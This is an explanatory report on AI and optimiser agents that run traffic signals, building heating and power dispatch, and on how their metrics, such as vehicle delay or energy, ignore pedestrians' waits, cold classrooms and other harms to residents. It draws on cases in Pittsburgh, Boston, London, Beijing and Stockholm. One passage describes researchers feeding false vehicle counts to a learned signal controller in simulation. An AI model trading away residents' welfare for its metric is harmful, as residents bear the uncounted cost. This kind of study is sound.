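# How AI agents running city infrastructure should weigh their target metric against harm to residents

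## What does a city hand over when it lets an AI agent run its infrastructure?

Cities and utilities use software to time traffic signals, heat and cool buildings, and match electricity supply with demand. The operator gives each system a number to improve, such as the average delay per vehicle or the energy a building uses, and the software adjusts the equipment to do so. Residents have interests that the number doesn't measure, so improving it can leave some of them worse off.

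A simple example is the length of a traffic signal's cycle, the time the signal takes to serve every direction once. Each switch between directions wastes a few seconds while one stream clears the junction and the next gets moving, so a signal that switches less often can let more vehicles through. *Traffic Signal Timing and Phasing* (2015), an explainer on the Minnesota community site Streets.mn, describes an extreme case in which the highway US 10 had an eight-minute green at Royalton on summer Friday evenings. With another 30 seconds of green for the side street, some direction has a green light 98% of the time, which implies about ten wasted seconds per cycle. The same ten seconds in a 60-second cycle would leave only 83%. According to *Reducing delay*, by the engineering firm Mead & Hunt, longer cycles help when roads are congested, but only up to a point.

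Longer signal cycles make people on foot wait longer. *Signal Cycle Lengths*, from the US National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), compares two timings for an avenue with small side streets. A 120-second cycle gives the avenue 96 seconds of green and the side street 24, while a 60-second cycle gives them 36 and 24. Someone crossing the avenue walks during the side street's green. If the Walk signal lasts *w* seconds in a cycle of *C* seconds, a person arriving at a random moment has a (*C* − *w*)/*C* chance of having to wait, and the average wait in that case is (*C* − *w*)/2 seconds. The expected wait is therefore (*C* − *w*)²/2*C*. With a Walk signal of seven seconds, which NACTO gives as the required minimum, the expected wait is 53 seconds in the long cycle and 23 in the short one.

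Engineers can easily miss this loss. *Traffic Signal Control Strategies for Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (National Academies, 2022) reports that they have traditionally timed US signals to minimise motor vehicle delay. The software they normally use does not calculate pedestrian delay, according to *Signal timing for pedestrians and bicyclists*, an article by Kittelson, the engineering firm that co-wrote the National Academies guidebook. Kittelson adds that vehicle delay can average as little as 20 seconds at a junction where pedestrian delay averages 80, and that people become very likely to cross against the signal once average pedestrian delay passes 60 seconds.

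In this example, the average delay per vehicle is the *delegated metric*, the number the city tells an agent to improve. The longer wait at the kerb is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that is not measured by its metric. *Resident welfare* means residents' safety, health, time, comfort and power supply, and a fair share of each. An *agent* is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, including both a decades-old optimiser and a language model with access to tools. The choice of metric also has a large effect on who waits. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, imagines a school junction at 8:30 in the morning, with queuing cars, a full bus, a cyclist and children on foot, and argues that the hard part is deciding whose time matters most.

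### What the agent senses, changes and counts

A traffic signal controller detects vehicles through wire loops in the road, cameras or radar, and pedestrians press buttons to request a crossing. An ordinary actuated signal extends the green while vehicles keep arriving and ends it when none has arrived for a set time. Adaptive signal control changes the timing plan itself as traffic changes. It adjusts the length of the cycle, how the cycle is divided between streets, and the offset between neighbouring junctions that lets a group of cars meet one green after another. The system makes decisions about a single green every few seconds and can change the plan within minutes. The usual metric is vehicle delay, often alongside queue length or the number of stops. The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) warns that adaptive control can lengthen cycles and worsen conditions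 for people outside cars, and would limit it to suburbs and event venues.

In a building, the agent reads room temperatures and sometimes humidity, carbon dioxide and occupancy, along with weather forecasts and electricity prices. It can move thermostat setpoints, slow the fans, close the dampers that admit outside air, or change the temperature of the boiler and chiller water. Walls and furniture store heat, so decisions take time to have an effect. A supervisory controller therefore acts about every 15 minutes, while simpler local controls hold each setpoint in between. Its metric is normally energy in kilowatt-hours, or the bill. Comfort is usually defined as a permitted temperature range, which doesn't account for draughts or, where there is no carbon dioxide sensor, stale air.

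Electricity control happens on several timescales. The grid's frequency drifts within seconds when supply and demand diverge, so automatic controls adjust generators and batteries every few seconds. Dispatch, which sets how much each plant should produce, typically happens every few minutes. Hours or a day ahead, operators choose which plants to start. The software uses measurements of flows and voltages, along with forecasts of demand and weather. It can raise or lower generation, charge batteries, or use demand response, which cuts or shifts customers' electricity use to help balance the grid. In an emergency, operators or automatic relays disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding.

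The usual metric for power dispatch is the cost of meeting demand. Any schedule must also satisfy physical constraints. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the heat that lines can bear, voltage limits and the speed at which a plant can change its output. A schedule could satisfy all of these and still interrupt power to the same households each time.

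These time scales affect how much a person can check. An engineer can read tomorrow's plant schedule before it takes effect, and could in principle check a building's settings every 15 minutes. But nobody can approve a longer green light while a car is approaching the junction.

### Three degrees of delegation

A city delegates least when the software only *recommends* changes and an engineer decides whether to make them. When the software *acts within limits*, it changes the equipment itself, within bounds that people have set beforehand, such as the minimum and maximum length of a green light. When it *acts freely*, it may take any action the equipment allows. An engineer who accepts every recommendation has, in practice, handed the decision to the software.

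*Autonomous cities and AI*, Geray's guide for a United Nations smart-city programme, divides the same range into four levels. A "human-in-the-loop" system only recommends. A "human-on-the-loop" system acts within tight limits while an operator watches and can step in. In a "human-in-command" system, people write the rules and the objective in advance but take no part in individual actions. A "human-out-of-the-loop" system runs without monitoring, and nobody can override it during operation. The presence of an operator matters to residents because most side effects break no rule. For example, a two-minute wait at a crossing may be within the limits, and only somebody watching would notice that a crowd has built up on the kerb.

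By late 2026, traffic systems ranged from those that recommended changes to those that made them automatically, though Geray still described the autonomous city as a whole as "largely exploratory". North Carolina's transport department has AI software of the first kind covering 2,500 signals. It uses data from connected vehicles to help engineers improve the timings but does not control the signals in real time, according to Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals*, which relies on the supplier's announcement.

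Beijing has delegated more to a system in Chaoyang district, which has been in service since June 2026 and now covers 62 junctions. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes it as five cooperating agents. A diagnosis agent finds congestion and its cause, an optimisation agent writes a new timing plan, and a control agent sends the plan to the signals. Automatic checks, which take 15 to 20 minutes a round, replace staff who used to read reports junction by junction. The traffic authority guides the deployment, but Beijing Daily doesn't mention whether an engineer approves each plan or what limits bind the system, so it is unclear exactly how much the system can do on its own. Average delay at the main junctions fell by at least 15% and stops on the main road fell by 25.2%, but the article gives no figure for pedestrians.

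The limits on the software are easier to see in Beijing's Haidian district. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that software at 19 junctions there generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and lengthens a congested green by 1 to 15 seconds. Vehicle speeds rose by about 21% at 13 of those junctions. The cameras also detect pedestrians, and Gong's *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (2026) describes digital replicas of both vehicles and people on foot, but detecting pedestrians evidently doesn't mean counting their time. By November, a driver's phone in Beijing could announce that the green ahead had been extended by ten seconds and that the car should get through, according to the opening scene of People's Daily Online's *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026).

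In a third Beijing district, Tongzhou, the software changes its method with the amount of traffic. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)* that each junction adjusts itself when roads are quiet. As traffic builds, a "green wave" carries vehicles through three or four junctions, and at peak hours the system coordinates the whole region and diverts traffic at its edge. The paper reports a 15.6% rise in average vehicle speed and a 32.5% fall in travel time on main roads, but does not report what happened on the streets that receive the diverted traffic. The Beijing results appear to be simple before-and-after comparisons, which cannot separate the software's effect from other changes over the same months.

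It is unclear whether Shanghai's AI model controls traffic signals directly or advises staff. The city credits the model, which is used at 360 junctions, with a 12.9% rise in vehicle speeds. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) says the model generates "optimal solutions", which could go to the signals or to staff. A planned Australian pilot would allow a wider range of actions because its hardware handles each traffic movement separately, with no preset order or grouping of lights, according to GovTech Review's *City of Moreton Bay to pilot AI-powered traffic signalling*. NRMA's *Could AI control traffic lights* reports that the researchers have chosen one quiet junction and plan to start in late 2026, with work continuing until 2029.

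### Optimisers, learned controllers and language models

Much of what cities call AI traffic control descends from optimisers that engineers wrote in the late twentieth century. The widely used systems SCOOT and SCATS continually adjust signal timings to the traffic flows that sensors measure. With proper calibration, they can improve travel times by 10 to 20%, according to Alsaqabi (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*. People chose the rules these systems follow, so an engineer can trace a bad decision to a rule and change it. A learned controller's way of reacting instead develops during training. Language-model agents, which are newer still, plan in text and call other programs to do the calculations. In electricity, their skills have "barely reached" engineering workflows that demand verified computation, according to Rojas and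 colleagues.

Most learned signal controllers come from reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. At a single junction, the *state* is the information the controller receives at each step, such as the queue on every approach and which direction has the green. The *action* is its choice, such as holding the green for five more seconds or switching. The *reward* is a number it receives afterwards, which is higher when fewer vehicles are waiting. Training usually runs in a simulator over many thousands of steps, and gradually makes the actions that lead to more total reward more likely, including reward that arrives minutes later. The designer specifies the reward but not how to run the junction, which the controller learns through training.

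The exact formula therefore matters a great deal. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a simulation of one hypothetical junction, the reward at each moment is

r = − Σ (d_v / d_max),

where d_v is the delay of vehicle v, d_max is the longest delay the designers expect, and the sum runs over all vehicles approaching the junction. Suppose d_max is 120 seconds and a longer green saves ten cars 12 seconds each. The reward rises by 10 × 12/120 = 1. If the same green makes twenty people on foot wait another 30 seconds, the reward does not change. An engineer with a fixed plan might make that trade once, by oversight. Training pushes the controller towards making it whenever the chance arises.

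Designers can count pedestrians' waits in the reward instead of leaving them as a side effect. The reward in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) counts delayed people, including bus passengers and pedestrians. The reward in *DeCoR* (2026) has separate terms for vehicles and pedestrians, each with its own weights.

The evidence for learned controllers still comes mostly from simulations. In Alsaqabi's simulation of a junction in Kuwait, a learned controller cut average vehicle delay by 46% compared with a fixed plan and by 34% compared with an actuated signal. carsales' *Clever AI-controlled traffic lights trialled* (2022) reported a street trial in the German town of Lemgo, but the 10 to 15% improvement it cited also came from simulations. In University of Minnesota CTS's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, the engineer Raphael Stern calls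 use on real signals "just a matter of time". His team also found that the method is vulnerable to false data. When the researchers fed false vehicle counts to a learned controller in a simulation of four Minnesota junctions, its performance deteriorated quickly, while the fixed plan, which uses no live data, was unaffected.

Designers have four main tools for protecting residents from a metric that leaves out harm to them. Weights add residents' losses to the metric at a stated rate, such as counting each second a pedestrian waits as two seconds of vehicle delay. An impact measure is a general formula for how much an agent has changed the world, and it lets designers penalise side effects that nobody thought to list. An action constraint is a limit the agent may not break, however much doing so would improve its metric, such as a maximum wait at any crossing. Escalation means the agent hands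 a decision to a person instead of acting, which is practical only when there is time for the person to answer.

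## What have adaptive traffic signals done to people on foot and on side streets?

Pittsburgh has run an adaptive signal system called Surtrac since 2012, long enough for residents and reporters to notice side effects as well as gains. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Surtrac and installed it at nine junctions in the East Liberty neighbourhood, where three main roads cross in a triangle and about 30,000 vehicles pass each day. Each junction is run by a small computer in its roadside cabinet, which exchanges forecasts with neighbouring junctions rather than relying on a central computer.

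### How Surtrac divides the green time

*SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) treats a junction as a machine that can do one job at a time, where a job is a group of vehicles queuing or travelling close together. Cameras count vehicles at the stop line and further back. The software uses these counts to estimate each group's size, when it will arrive and how long it will take to clear. It then searches for the order of jobs with the lowest total delay for all the vehicles it expects in the next two minutes, and sets the green lights to follow that order. Each junction sends its neighbours a forecast of the vehicles heading their way, and can redo the whole calculation every second.

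Suppose twelve cars will arrive on the avenue over the next 15 seconds while one car waits on the side street. Stopping the twelve would add more delay than holding the one, so the avenue keeps its green. If four people are waiting beside that car to cross the avenue, their delay isn't counted. Letting them cross would also hold up avenue traffic for longer, because pressing the crossing button typically adds 20 seconds or more to the side street's minimum green, according to *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2014).

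The ordinary signal controller still constrains Surtrac by enforcing minimum and maximum green times and the safety gaps between greens. For the installation, however, Smith and colleagues extended the maximum greens so that a busy direction could run for longer, which also raised the longest possible wait for everyone else.

The developers tested the pilot by driving its 12 busiest routes, first in March 2012 under the old signals and then in June under Surtrac. In each month they drove every route three times in each of four periods of the day, plus once more during a Friday rush hour. Weighted by traffic, travel time fell by 26%, the number of stops by 31% and waiting time by 41%. The often-quoted 21% cut in emissions is an estimate from a fuel-consumption model. Thirteen runs per condition is a small sample, but the gains are large, and traffic was about 5% heavier in June, which should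 have worked against Surtrac.

Some drivers lost time under Surtrac. At midday, 11 of the 12 routes improved on every measure, but in each of the other three periods only eight did. According to the US Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013), the routes that did worse were generally those the old rush-hour plans had favoured, and no route did worse in all four periods. The test did not measure how long people on foot waited, and it could not reveal delays on quiet side streets outside the 12 routes, because nobody drove those streets for the test.

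### Did people on foot wait longer?

People walking and cycling in East Liberty noticed that they were waiting longer at corners while cars idled less, according to *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* (Simek, 2022). Nick Ross, Pittsburgh's chief traffic engineer and a cycling advocate, told Simek that the first version was "very good at moving cars" but had flaws common to adaptive systems, many of which favour one way of travelling at the expense of others. Earlier, when the city was planning to add 150 more junctions, Todd Derr, a volunteer with the cycling group BikePGH, told The Pitt News, a student newspaper, that in his experience pressing the button didn't seem to bring the Walk signal any sooner, and that this encouraged people to cross against the light. A student interviewed for the same article expected a longer walk to class, but the city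 had not yet installed the new signals.

These are impressions, and people remember a long wait better than a short one, but they are consistent with the system's design. Simek blames the sensors, mainly cameras trained on vehicles, but they are only part of the cause. Xie and colleagues describe how, by 2013, the software also received every press of a pedestrian button, so it could detect that someone was waiting but not how many people were. Better cameras would have counted the people at the kerb, but the software would still have left their wait out of the total.

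Xie and colleagues measured pedestrian waits at one junction on one day, 31 May 2013. Many people cross Penn Avenue there because heavy turning traffic makes the next junction more dangerous. For much of the day, about 1,800 vehicles passed through each hour, while the pedestrian button was pressed about ten times. The researchers recorded the longest wait between a press and the Walk signal in each hour, and plotted it beside the average delay predicted by a standard US engineering formula. They had no measurements from before Surtrac, so they could not test the complaint that waits had grown, and nobody appears to have published a comparison that could settle it.

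The same paper describes a change meant to help pedestrians. Letting them cross at this junction takes 39 seconds, with 26 for the Walk phase and 13 for the yellow and all-red intervals on either side. About 20 vehicles arrive on Penn Avenue in that time. Under the new rule, the signal switches when someone presses the button or when more than one car is waiting on the side street. A single car doesn't trigger it. The software times the switch for just after the last of a group of cars from the neighbouring junction has gone through, so pedestrians get a more dependable turn, but it comes when it least disturbs the traffic.

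Another of their findings indirectly supports the complaints. At the busiest junction in the network, Surtrac gave longer greens to the main flows during peak periods, so there were fewer signal cycles per hour. This left pedestrians fewer chances to cross at the hours when many people are walking to work or to a bus. Fixed plans often use longer cycles at rush hour too, so even this does not show that Surtrac made matters worse.

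Stephen Smith, who led the work, told Simek that the team considered other ways of travelling very early on, and that the scheduling method "applies equally to pedestrians". Pedestrians are hard to detect, however, because they stop, turn round and walk against the flow. In 2018 Smith's laboratory built PedPal, a prototype phone app that lets pedestrians with disabilities tell the signal how much time they need to cross. A later update, Routecast, accepts data from buses, connected cars, electric bikes and the phones of pedestrians who agree to share their location. In early tests it moved traffic through the network up to 35% faster when vehicles shared their routes. Simek gives no result for people on foot.

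Surtrac spread well before any such result. USDOT's *Surtrac for the People* (2018) has "pedestrian friendly extensions" in its title, but the only effects it reports are a 40% cut in vehicle waiting and a 20% cut in emissions. By then Surtrac ran 50 junctions in Pittsburgh and had funding for 150 more. According to Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022), the city was extending it along eight busy corridors, and 22 cities were using it.

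### Boston: an adviser that engineers often overrule

Boston took a more cautious approach in 2024 when it began using Google's Project Green Light. The software works out each junction's existing timing from the movements of phones in traffic, looks for a small change that would reduce delay, and sends it to the city's engineers. They decide whether to make the change, as the software has no connection to the signals. A typical suggestion moves five seconds from one phase to another. A few weeks later, the software reports what happened to traffic and recommends keeping or undoing the change.

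Jascha Franklin-Hodge, who ran Boston's streets department, describes the results in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. The city has acted on recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signals. Delay fell by 13% on average at the junctions it changed, and by 27% at several busy ones in the Back Bay neighbourhood. Engineers later reversed the changes at about a third of the junctions (at least 75) because they had brought no improvement or had made things worse. Franklin-Hodge doesn't specify whether the 13% includes those junctions. If it doesn't, the average recommendation the city tried reduced delay by less than 13%.

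A system acting on its own would have made the same unsuccessful changes, but it could also have undone them, since the later measurement can be automatic. The engineers' review beforehand is harder to replace. Franklin-Hodge gives the example of a busy junction near a train station, where a longer cycle might improve traffic flow but would make pedestrians, the main users of the street there, wait longer. Green Light's measurements come from vehicles, so the change would look like a success and the software would presumably recommend keeping it. Only an engineer who knows the station is there can stop this mistake. The software also sometimes misreads the order of the lights at complicated junctions, and engineers catch those errors too.

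The engineers can't easily judge the effect further down the road. Green Light can coordinate neighbouring signals, but it does not analyse a whole corridor or network. Franklin-Hodge warns that a change that helps one junction may move the queue to the next, where there is less room for it. The queue could then block other traffic or even reduce the number of vehicles that get through. A 13% improvement measured at the changed junctions would not include that loss. His article includes no estimate of how often this happens.

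Other cities have turned down Green Light's advice for similar reasons. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that the software tries to reduce only the number of times private vehicles stop. Google chose its early test junctions to avoid complications such as bus lanes, bike lanes and busy pedestrian crossings, so its early figure of up to 30% fewer stops comes from places where the side effects were likely to be smallest. Seattle reversed one change that brought no net benefit. Software that counts only stops also can't distinguish a badly timed red light from one that protects a quiet street. Engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored Green Light's suggestions because they had deliberately timed signals to favour buses or to discourage drivers from cutting through residential areas.

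### London: green for pedestrians until a vehicle comes

At an ordinary British crossing away from a junction, traffic has a green light until someone presses the button. In May and June 2021, Transport for London (TfL) reversed this default at 18 such crossings, under the name Green Person Authority. Under the control rule, which involves no learning or forecasting, pedestrians have a green signal until a detector registers an approaching vehicle. Their signal then turns red, with the usual time for people to finish crossing, and the vehicle gets a green. One detector sits well back from the crossing so that drivers seldom have to stop completely, and another at the stop line detects any vehicle the first one misses.

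TfL chose sites that already had suitable equipment and were near places such as schools, shops and stations. It surveyed 16 of them on weekdays and nine at weekends, with the signals in their ordinary mode and again in the new one, counting vehicles, bicycles and people who disobeyed the lights. TfL's *Green Person Authority* (2021) reports these results:

| Measure | Change with pedestrian priority |
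|---|---|
| Pedestrian green time, 7am to 7pm | 56 more minutes per crossing on average |
| Time saved by all pedestrians together | 1.3 hours a day per crossing on average |
| Pedestrians obeying the signal | up 13% on average |
| Bus journey times | largest increase 9 seconds |
| General traffic journey times | largest increase 11 seconds; average 0.1 seconds shorter |
| Cyclists' journey times | not calculated |

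TfL attributes the small changes for buses and cars to ordinary fluctuation and concludes that the effect on them was neutral. The trial had no comparison group of unchanged crossings, and traffic was still recovering from the pandemic, but an effect large enough to trouble drivers would probably have been visible.

Pedestrians gained more at crossings with less traffic. Crossings with fewer than 7,000 vehicles between 7am and 7pm gained 60 to 120 minutes of pedestrian green, while busier ones gained only 10 to 35. The average across the trial was 56 minutes. Above 7,000 vehicles, there are few gaps in traffic when the signal can return to its default of pedestrian green, so it behaves much like an ordinary crossing. The trial doesn't show that London could give pedestrians a large gain on its main roads without slowing traffic, and TfL decided to concentrate on quieter roads in future.

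At some of the sites, TfL tried a stronger measure to protect pedestrians, a setting called "revert at max" that returned the green to them once a continuous stream of vehicles had held it for a fixed maximum time. In five of the 57 survey periods, significantly more drivers ran the red light, and all five were at crossings with this setting. TfL suspects that drivers thought the signal was broken or refused to accept the delay, and it switched the setting off everywhere.

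TfL didn't fully measure cyclists' losses. At Bishopsgate, in the financial district, far more cyclists ran the red light after the change, and TfL turned the system off there. Bishopsgate had 600 to 1,000 more bicycles per survey period than the other sites. TfL now restricts the design to places with no more than 150 bicycles an hour. Without journey times for cyclists, it is hard to tell how much delay they were refusing to accept.

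London has been slow to build on the trial. The sites cost an estimated £554,000 to design and deliver, and TfL made further sites conditional on funding. By March 2025, it had 21 in operation and 14 more on the way (Ames, 2025, *TfL adds more green by default pedestrian crossings*). For comparison, TfL's central system controls about 4,200 sets of signals.

### Beijing and San Anselmo

The newest deployments can detect pedestrians far better than Surtrac's first cameras could, but their published results are still about drivers. The clearest new figure for the signal agents in Beijing's Chaoyang district comes from *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), an editorial in the city newspaper 新京报. A driver making a round trip on Chaoyang Road passes 58 signals and, outside peak hours, now stops seven or eight times, down from 18 or 19. The editorial praises the time this frees for traffic police and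 calls for plans to let staff take over if sensors or networks fail. It does not mention how long people wait to cross Chaoyang Road or to turn onto it from a side street.

In Haidian district, a congestion index fell by about 19% at the 13 junctions where speeds rose, according to Beijing Daily. The newspaper compares the new software with signal timings that stay the same all day, so part of the gain may come from replacing a poor plan. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan who is developing a rival to Green Light, told Scientific American that such results are "all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to". Liu's early test in a Michigan town cut stops by as much as 30%, but Liu put little weight on the number because the town's old timings were out of date.

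San Anselmo, a small town in California, put an AI controller in charge of the busiest junction in Marin County in August 2025. The controller tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians in three dimensions, runs up to ten traffic simulations a second, and picks the best timing for either throughput or safety from a set of permitted plans. USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that time spent in traffic at the junction fell by about 30%, which saved drivers a combined 91 hours at a cost to the city of about 30 cents an hour. The summary doesn't say how long it took to save those hours, and it gives no results for pedestrians or cyclists, although the controller tracks both. The town presumably has the data to work out how long pedestrians waited, and publishing it would cost little.

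### Crashes, side streets, diverted traffic and emergency vehicles

No one has published a measured effect on crashes for any of these deployments. Fewer stops might reduce rear-end collisions. But NITC, a US transport research centre, notes in *Pedestrian signal timing can be improved through control strategies at intersections* that longer waits tempt people to cross against the signal, which can make crossing more dangerous. The closest thing to safety evidence is London's 13% rise in the number of pedestrians obeying the lights. TfL (2022) presented this as a lower risk of collision, but the trial did not count collisions, and some of the rise follows automatically from showing a green signal for longer. Serious crashes at any one junction are also so rare that a few months of data would prove little.

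京报网's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), a local news article, reports both Beijing's first use of a large AI model on its traffic signals and a 30% fall in crashes, but the crashes fell at a different junction. Engineers had redesigned that junction, in Xicheng district, by removing a contraflow lane, widening the cycle lane and improving the signals for left turns. The city also counted traffic violations, bicycle flow and hotline complaints there, and all of them improved, so it evidently can measure how a change affects residents. For the junctions under AI control, the article reports only that travel has become noticeably better.

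Evidence on side streets is almost as thin. Xie and colleagues followed one lightly used turn at Surtrac's busiest junction, where the software often skips the turning phase outside peak hours. The queue there failed to clear in only 0.11% of cycles, or about once a day. Drivers therefore rarely had to wait for a second turning phase, but the figure doesn't measure how long they waited for the first. The USDOT summary for San Anselmo gives only a total for the whole junction, which can improve while the least busy approach gets worse, because the busiest approaches contribute most of the vehicles.

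Adaptive signals could either reduce or increase cut-through traffic. If the main road flows better, fewer drivers have a reason to cut through residential streets, but timings that remove every deliberate delay can reopen the shortcuts that Manchester's engineers had closed. Faster roads may also attract more driving. Simek writes that East Liberty avoided the surge in congestion that added lanes tend to produce, but gives no traffic counts. The estimate of Surtrac's emissions savings multiplies the fuel saved on the test drives by the existing number of vehicles, so any extra trips would reduce the actual savings.

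There are no figures on how adaptive signals affect ambulances and fire engines. The nearest substitute is London's bus times, which barely changed. Emergency crews may benefit when the traffic ahead of them moves faster, but they may lose time if a queue has shifted to a junction where drivers have no room to pull aside. Cities could measure the effect by comparing emergency response times on the affected routes before and after the signals changed.

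## What happens to occupants when software cuts a building's energy use?

Heating and cooling software usually has better information about the people it affects than traffic signals do. Building sensors already measure some of the conditions occupants feel, while traffic signals often don't record how long people wait to cross. Designers can therefore account for discomfort from the start. Occupants can still be worse off if the software averages one cold room with many warm ones or saves energy by giving people less fresh air.

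### How software counts discomfort

When the software changes a building's thermostat setpoints, airflow or water temperature, occupants may notice warmth, stuffiness or dry air. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. In winter, for example, bringing in more outdoor air removes carbon dioxide, but that air is dry once heated, and heating it takes energy.

A reinforcement-learning controller learns from its reward how to balance energy use against occupants' comfort. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes one trained to cool a simulated data centre. The controller improved on the simulator's built-in control by 22%, and the paper cites as an advantage that "only a reward signal needs to be designed". In a school or an office, that signal has to cover everything the occupants would object to.

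The usual reward at each step is

r = − E − λD,

where E is the energy used in kilowatt-hours, D is the amount of discomfort, and λ is the number of kilowatt-hours the designer will spend to avoid one unit of discomfort. Suppose the permitted range is 20 to 24°C, which the Swedish Work Environment Authority recommends. The discomfort in a room at temperature T is then the number of degrees outside that range:

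d(T) = max(0, 20 − T) + max(0, T − 24).

The designer has to combine the conditions in all of a building's rooms into a single D. In a school with 20 classrooms, 19 might be at 21°C and one, at the end of a corridor, at 16°C. The average is 20.75°C, so a controller that uses only the average records no discomfort. The end classroom could fall to 1°C before the average left the permitted range.

Averaging discomfort instead of temperature helps, but it still dilutes the cold room. That room is 4 degrees too cold, so D = 4/20 = 0.2. If λ is 10, leaving the room cold adds a penalty equal to using another 2 kWh. Warming it might require hotter water in every radiator, which would use 3 kWh, so the controller leaves it cold. Designers can change this by squaring each room's discomfort before averaging. D is then 16/20 = 0.8, the penalty rises to 8 kWh, and heating the room becomes worthwhile.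 They can also base D on the worst room alone, but then improving any other room doesn't reduce the penalty.

In *CO2, temperature and RH in Swedish primary school classrooms*, Cabovská, Teli and colleagues (2025) monitored each of 45 classrooms in 23 Gothenburg schools for a week during the heating season. In the 15 rooms where fans supplied a constant flow of air, the temperature was outside the 20 to 24°C range for 24% of occupied time. Some of those rooms never left the range, while others were outside it most of the time.

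### Energy savings in Stockholm's schools

The largest documented case is in Stockholm, where the municipal company SISAB owns most of the city's schools and preschools. About 200,000 people spend their days in its buildings. In 2018 SISAB chose AI software from the Swedish firm Myrspoven, which designed the system with Schneider Electric, a large supplier of building controls. SISAB later named the system SOLIDA. It wanted to spend less on heating while keeping a steady 20°C indoors.

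SOLIDA uses model predictive control rather than reinforcement learning. For each property, it searches for a physically consistent equation that predicts how the building will respond to the weather, its occupants and its equipment. It then calculates which settings will use the least energy while keeping the indoor climate within set limits. Every 15 minutes it changes temperature setpoints and airflow itself. Staff used to change setpoints about once a month, so they can hardly review each decision now.

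The target of 20°C is also the bottom of the recommended range, so if room temperatures vary at all around it, some rooms will be too cold. The system uses 5,496 temperature sensors in buildings with about a million square metres of floor, or roughly one per 180 square metres. The Gothenburg classrooms averaged less than 60 square metres. Corridors and halls account for some of the difference, but some classrooms probably have no sensor, so the software can only infer their temperature from other rooms.

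*AI-Powered HVAC in Educational Buildings* (Paccou and Roussilhe, 2024) compared energy use in 2019, before most of the deployment, with 2023, adjusting for the weather and leaving out the pandemic years. It excluded 33 of the original 120 properties because energy data were missing or other energy projects would have distorted the result. In the remaining 87, district heating fell by 3.12%, from 76,586 to 74,198 megawatt-hours, and electricity fell by 8.93%, from 39,489 to 35,962 megawatt-hours. The average saving per property was 2.84% for heating and 8.66% for electricity, so a few large schools did not produce the whole effect.

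The heating figure is plausible. SISAB's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2024*, gives a similar figure of 2.5% less heat used in about 100 schools with the help of AI. It doesn't explain how SISAB arrived at that number, so it is only weak confirmation.

It is harder to know how much of the electricity saving came from the software. The study had no comparison group of schools without it, and assumed that SISAB would otherwise have made no further savings. The electricity total also includes lighting and appliances, which SOLIDA does not control. Swedish organisations had strong reasons to save energy between 2019 and 2023, whatever software they used. SISAB's sustainability report, *Hållbarhetsredovisning 2025*, puts the company's total energy use in 2025 at 10% below 2022. The city's auditors reviewed that reduction, and the measures they named were energy-saving maintenance, better-tuned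 heat pumps and help for tenants.

Schneider Electric has an interest in the outcome. Paccou directs research at its sustainability institute, while Roussilhe is an independent researcher who advised on the method and challenged the assumptions. The study reports some results that are awkward for the company. For example, older controllers in the schools can store only about 100,000 setting changes, so changing them every 15 minutes could shorten their life from ten years to just over four. The company's marketing was less careful. A Swedish advertisement, *Upptäck hur artificiell intelligens revolutionerar energihantering inom utbildningssektorn*, claims savings of €29.4 million a year, but in the study that is SISAB's entire annual energy bill.

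### Were the schools comfortable?

Paccou and Roussilhe set out to measure greenhouse gases, mineral use, energy use and the footprint of the AI system itself. They did not include indoor climate, although the software was reading thousands of temperature and carbon dioxide sensors. SISAB had installed the sensors before the software came into use, so it should be able to compare indoor conditions before and after.

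The study tested the effect on occupants only indirectly, through how far technicians drove. Paccou and Roussilhe reasoned that better control would lead to fewer complaints, so technicians would drive less. In SISAB's data, technicians still drove about 40 kilometres a day, with no significant change. Driving distance is weak evidence about comfort, since technicians also travel to repair doors and drains. If the software had made many schools noticeably colder, driving might have increased, but a few cold rooms in each school would probably not show up in the driving data.

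SISAB has said from the beginning that occupants benefit. *SOLIDA*, an early SISAB press release, reported happier customers after the first three properties went live. By 2025, the system covered more than 150 properties, and the company's sustainability report described the indoor environment as its most important parameter and said people's experience of it was improving. Neither document gives figures to support this.

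Dig-IT Lab's *SISAB* makes the most specific claim. This web page, from a project at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology in which SISAB takes part, reports that the average temperature rose by 1 degree and error reports fell by 23%, while energy use also fell. If this is right, the software made the schools warmer, and the worry about cold classrooms may be misplaced. But the page does not specify which schools or what period the figures cover, or whether the coldest rooms also got warmer.

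SISAB's published totals can't confirm the claim. The company received 34,908 service requests in 2022, 33,176 in 2023, 34,511 in 2024 and 32,187 in 2025. Requests fell about 8% over those three years, but the totals cover every type of fault in every property, including properties without AI.

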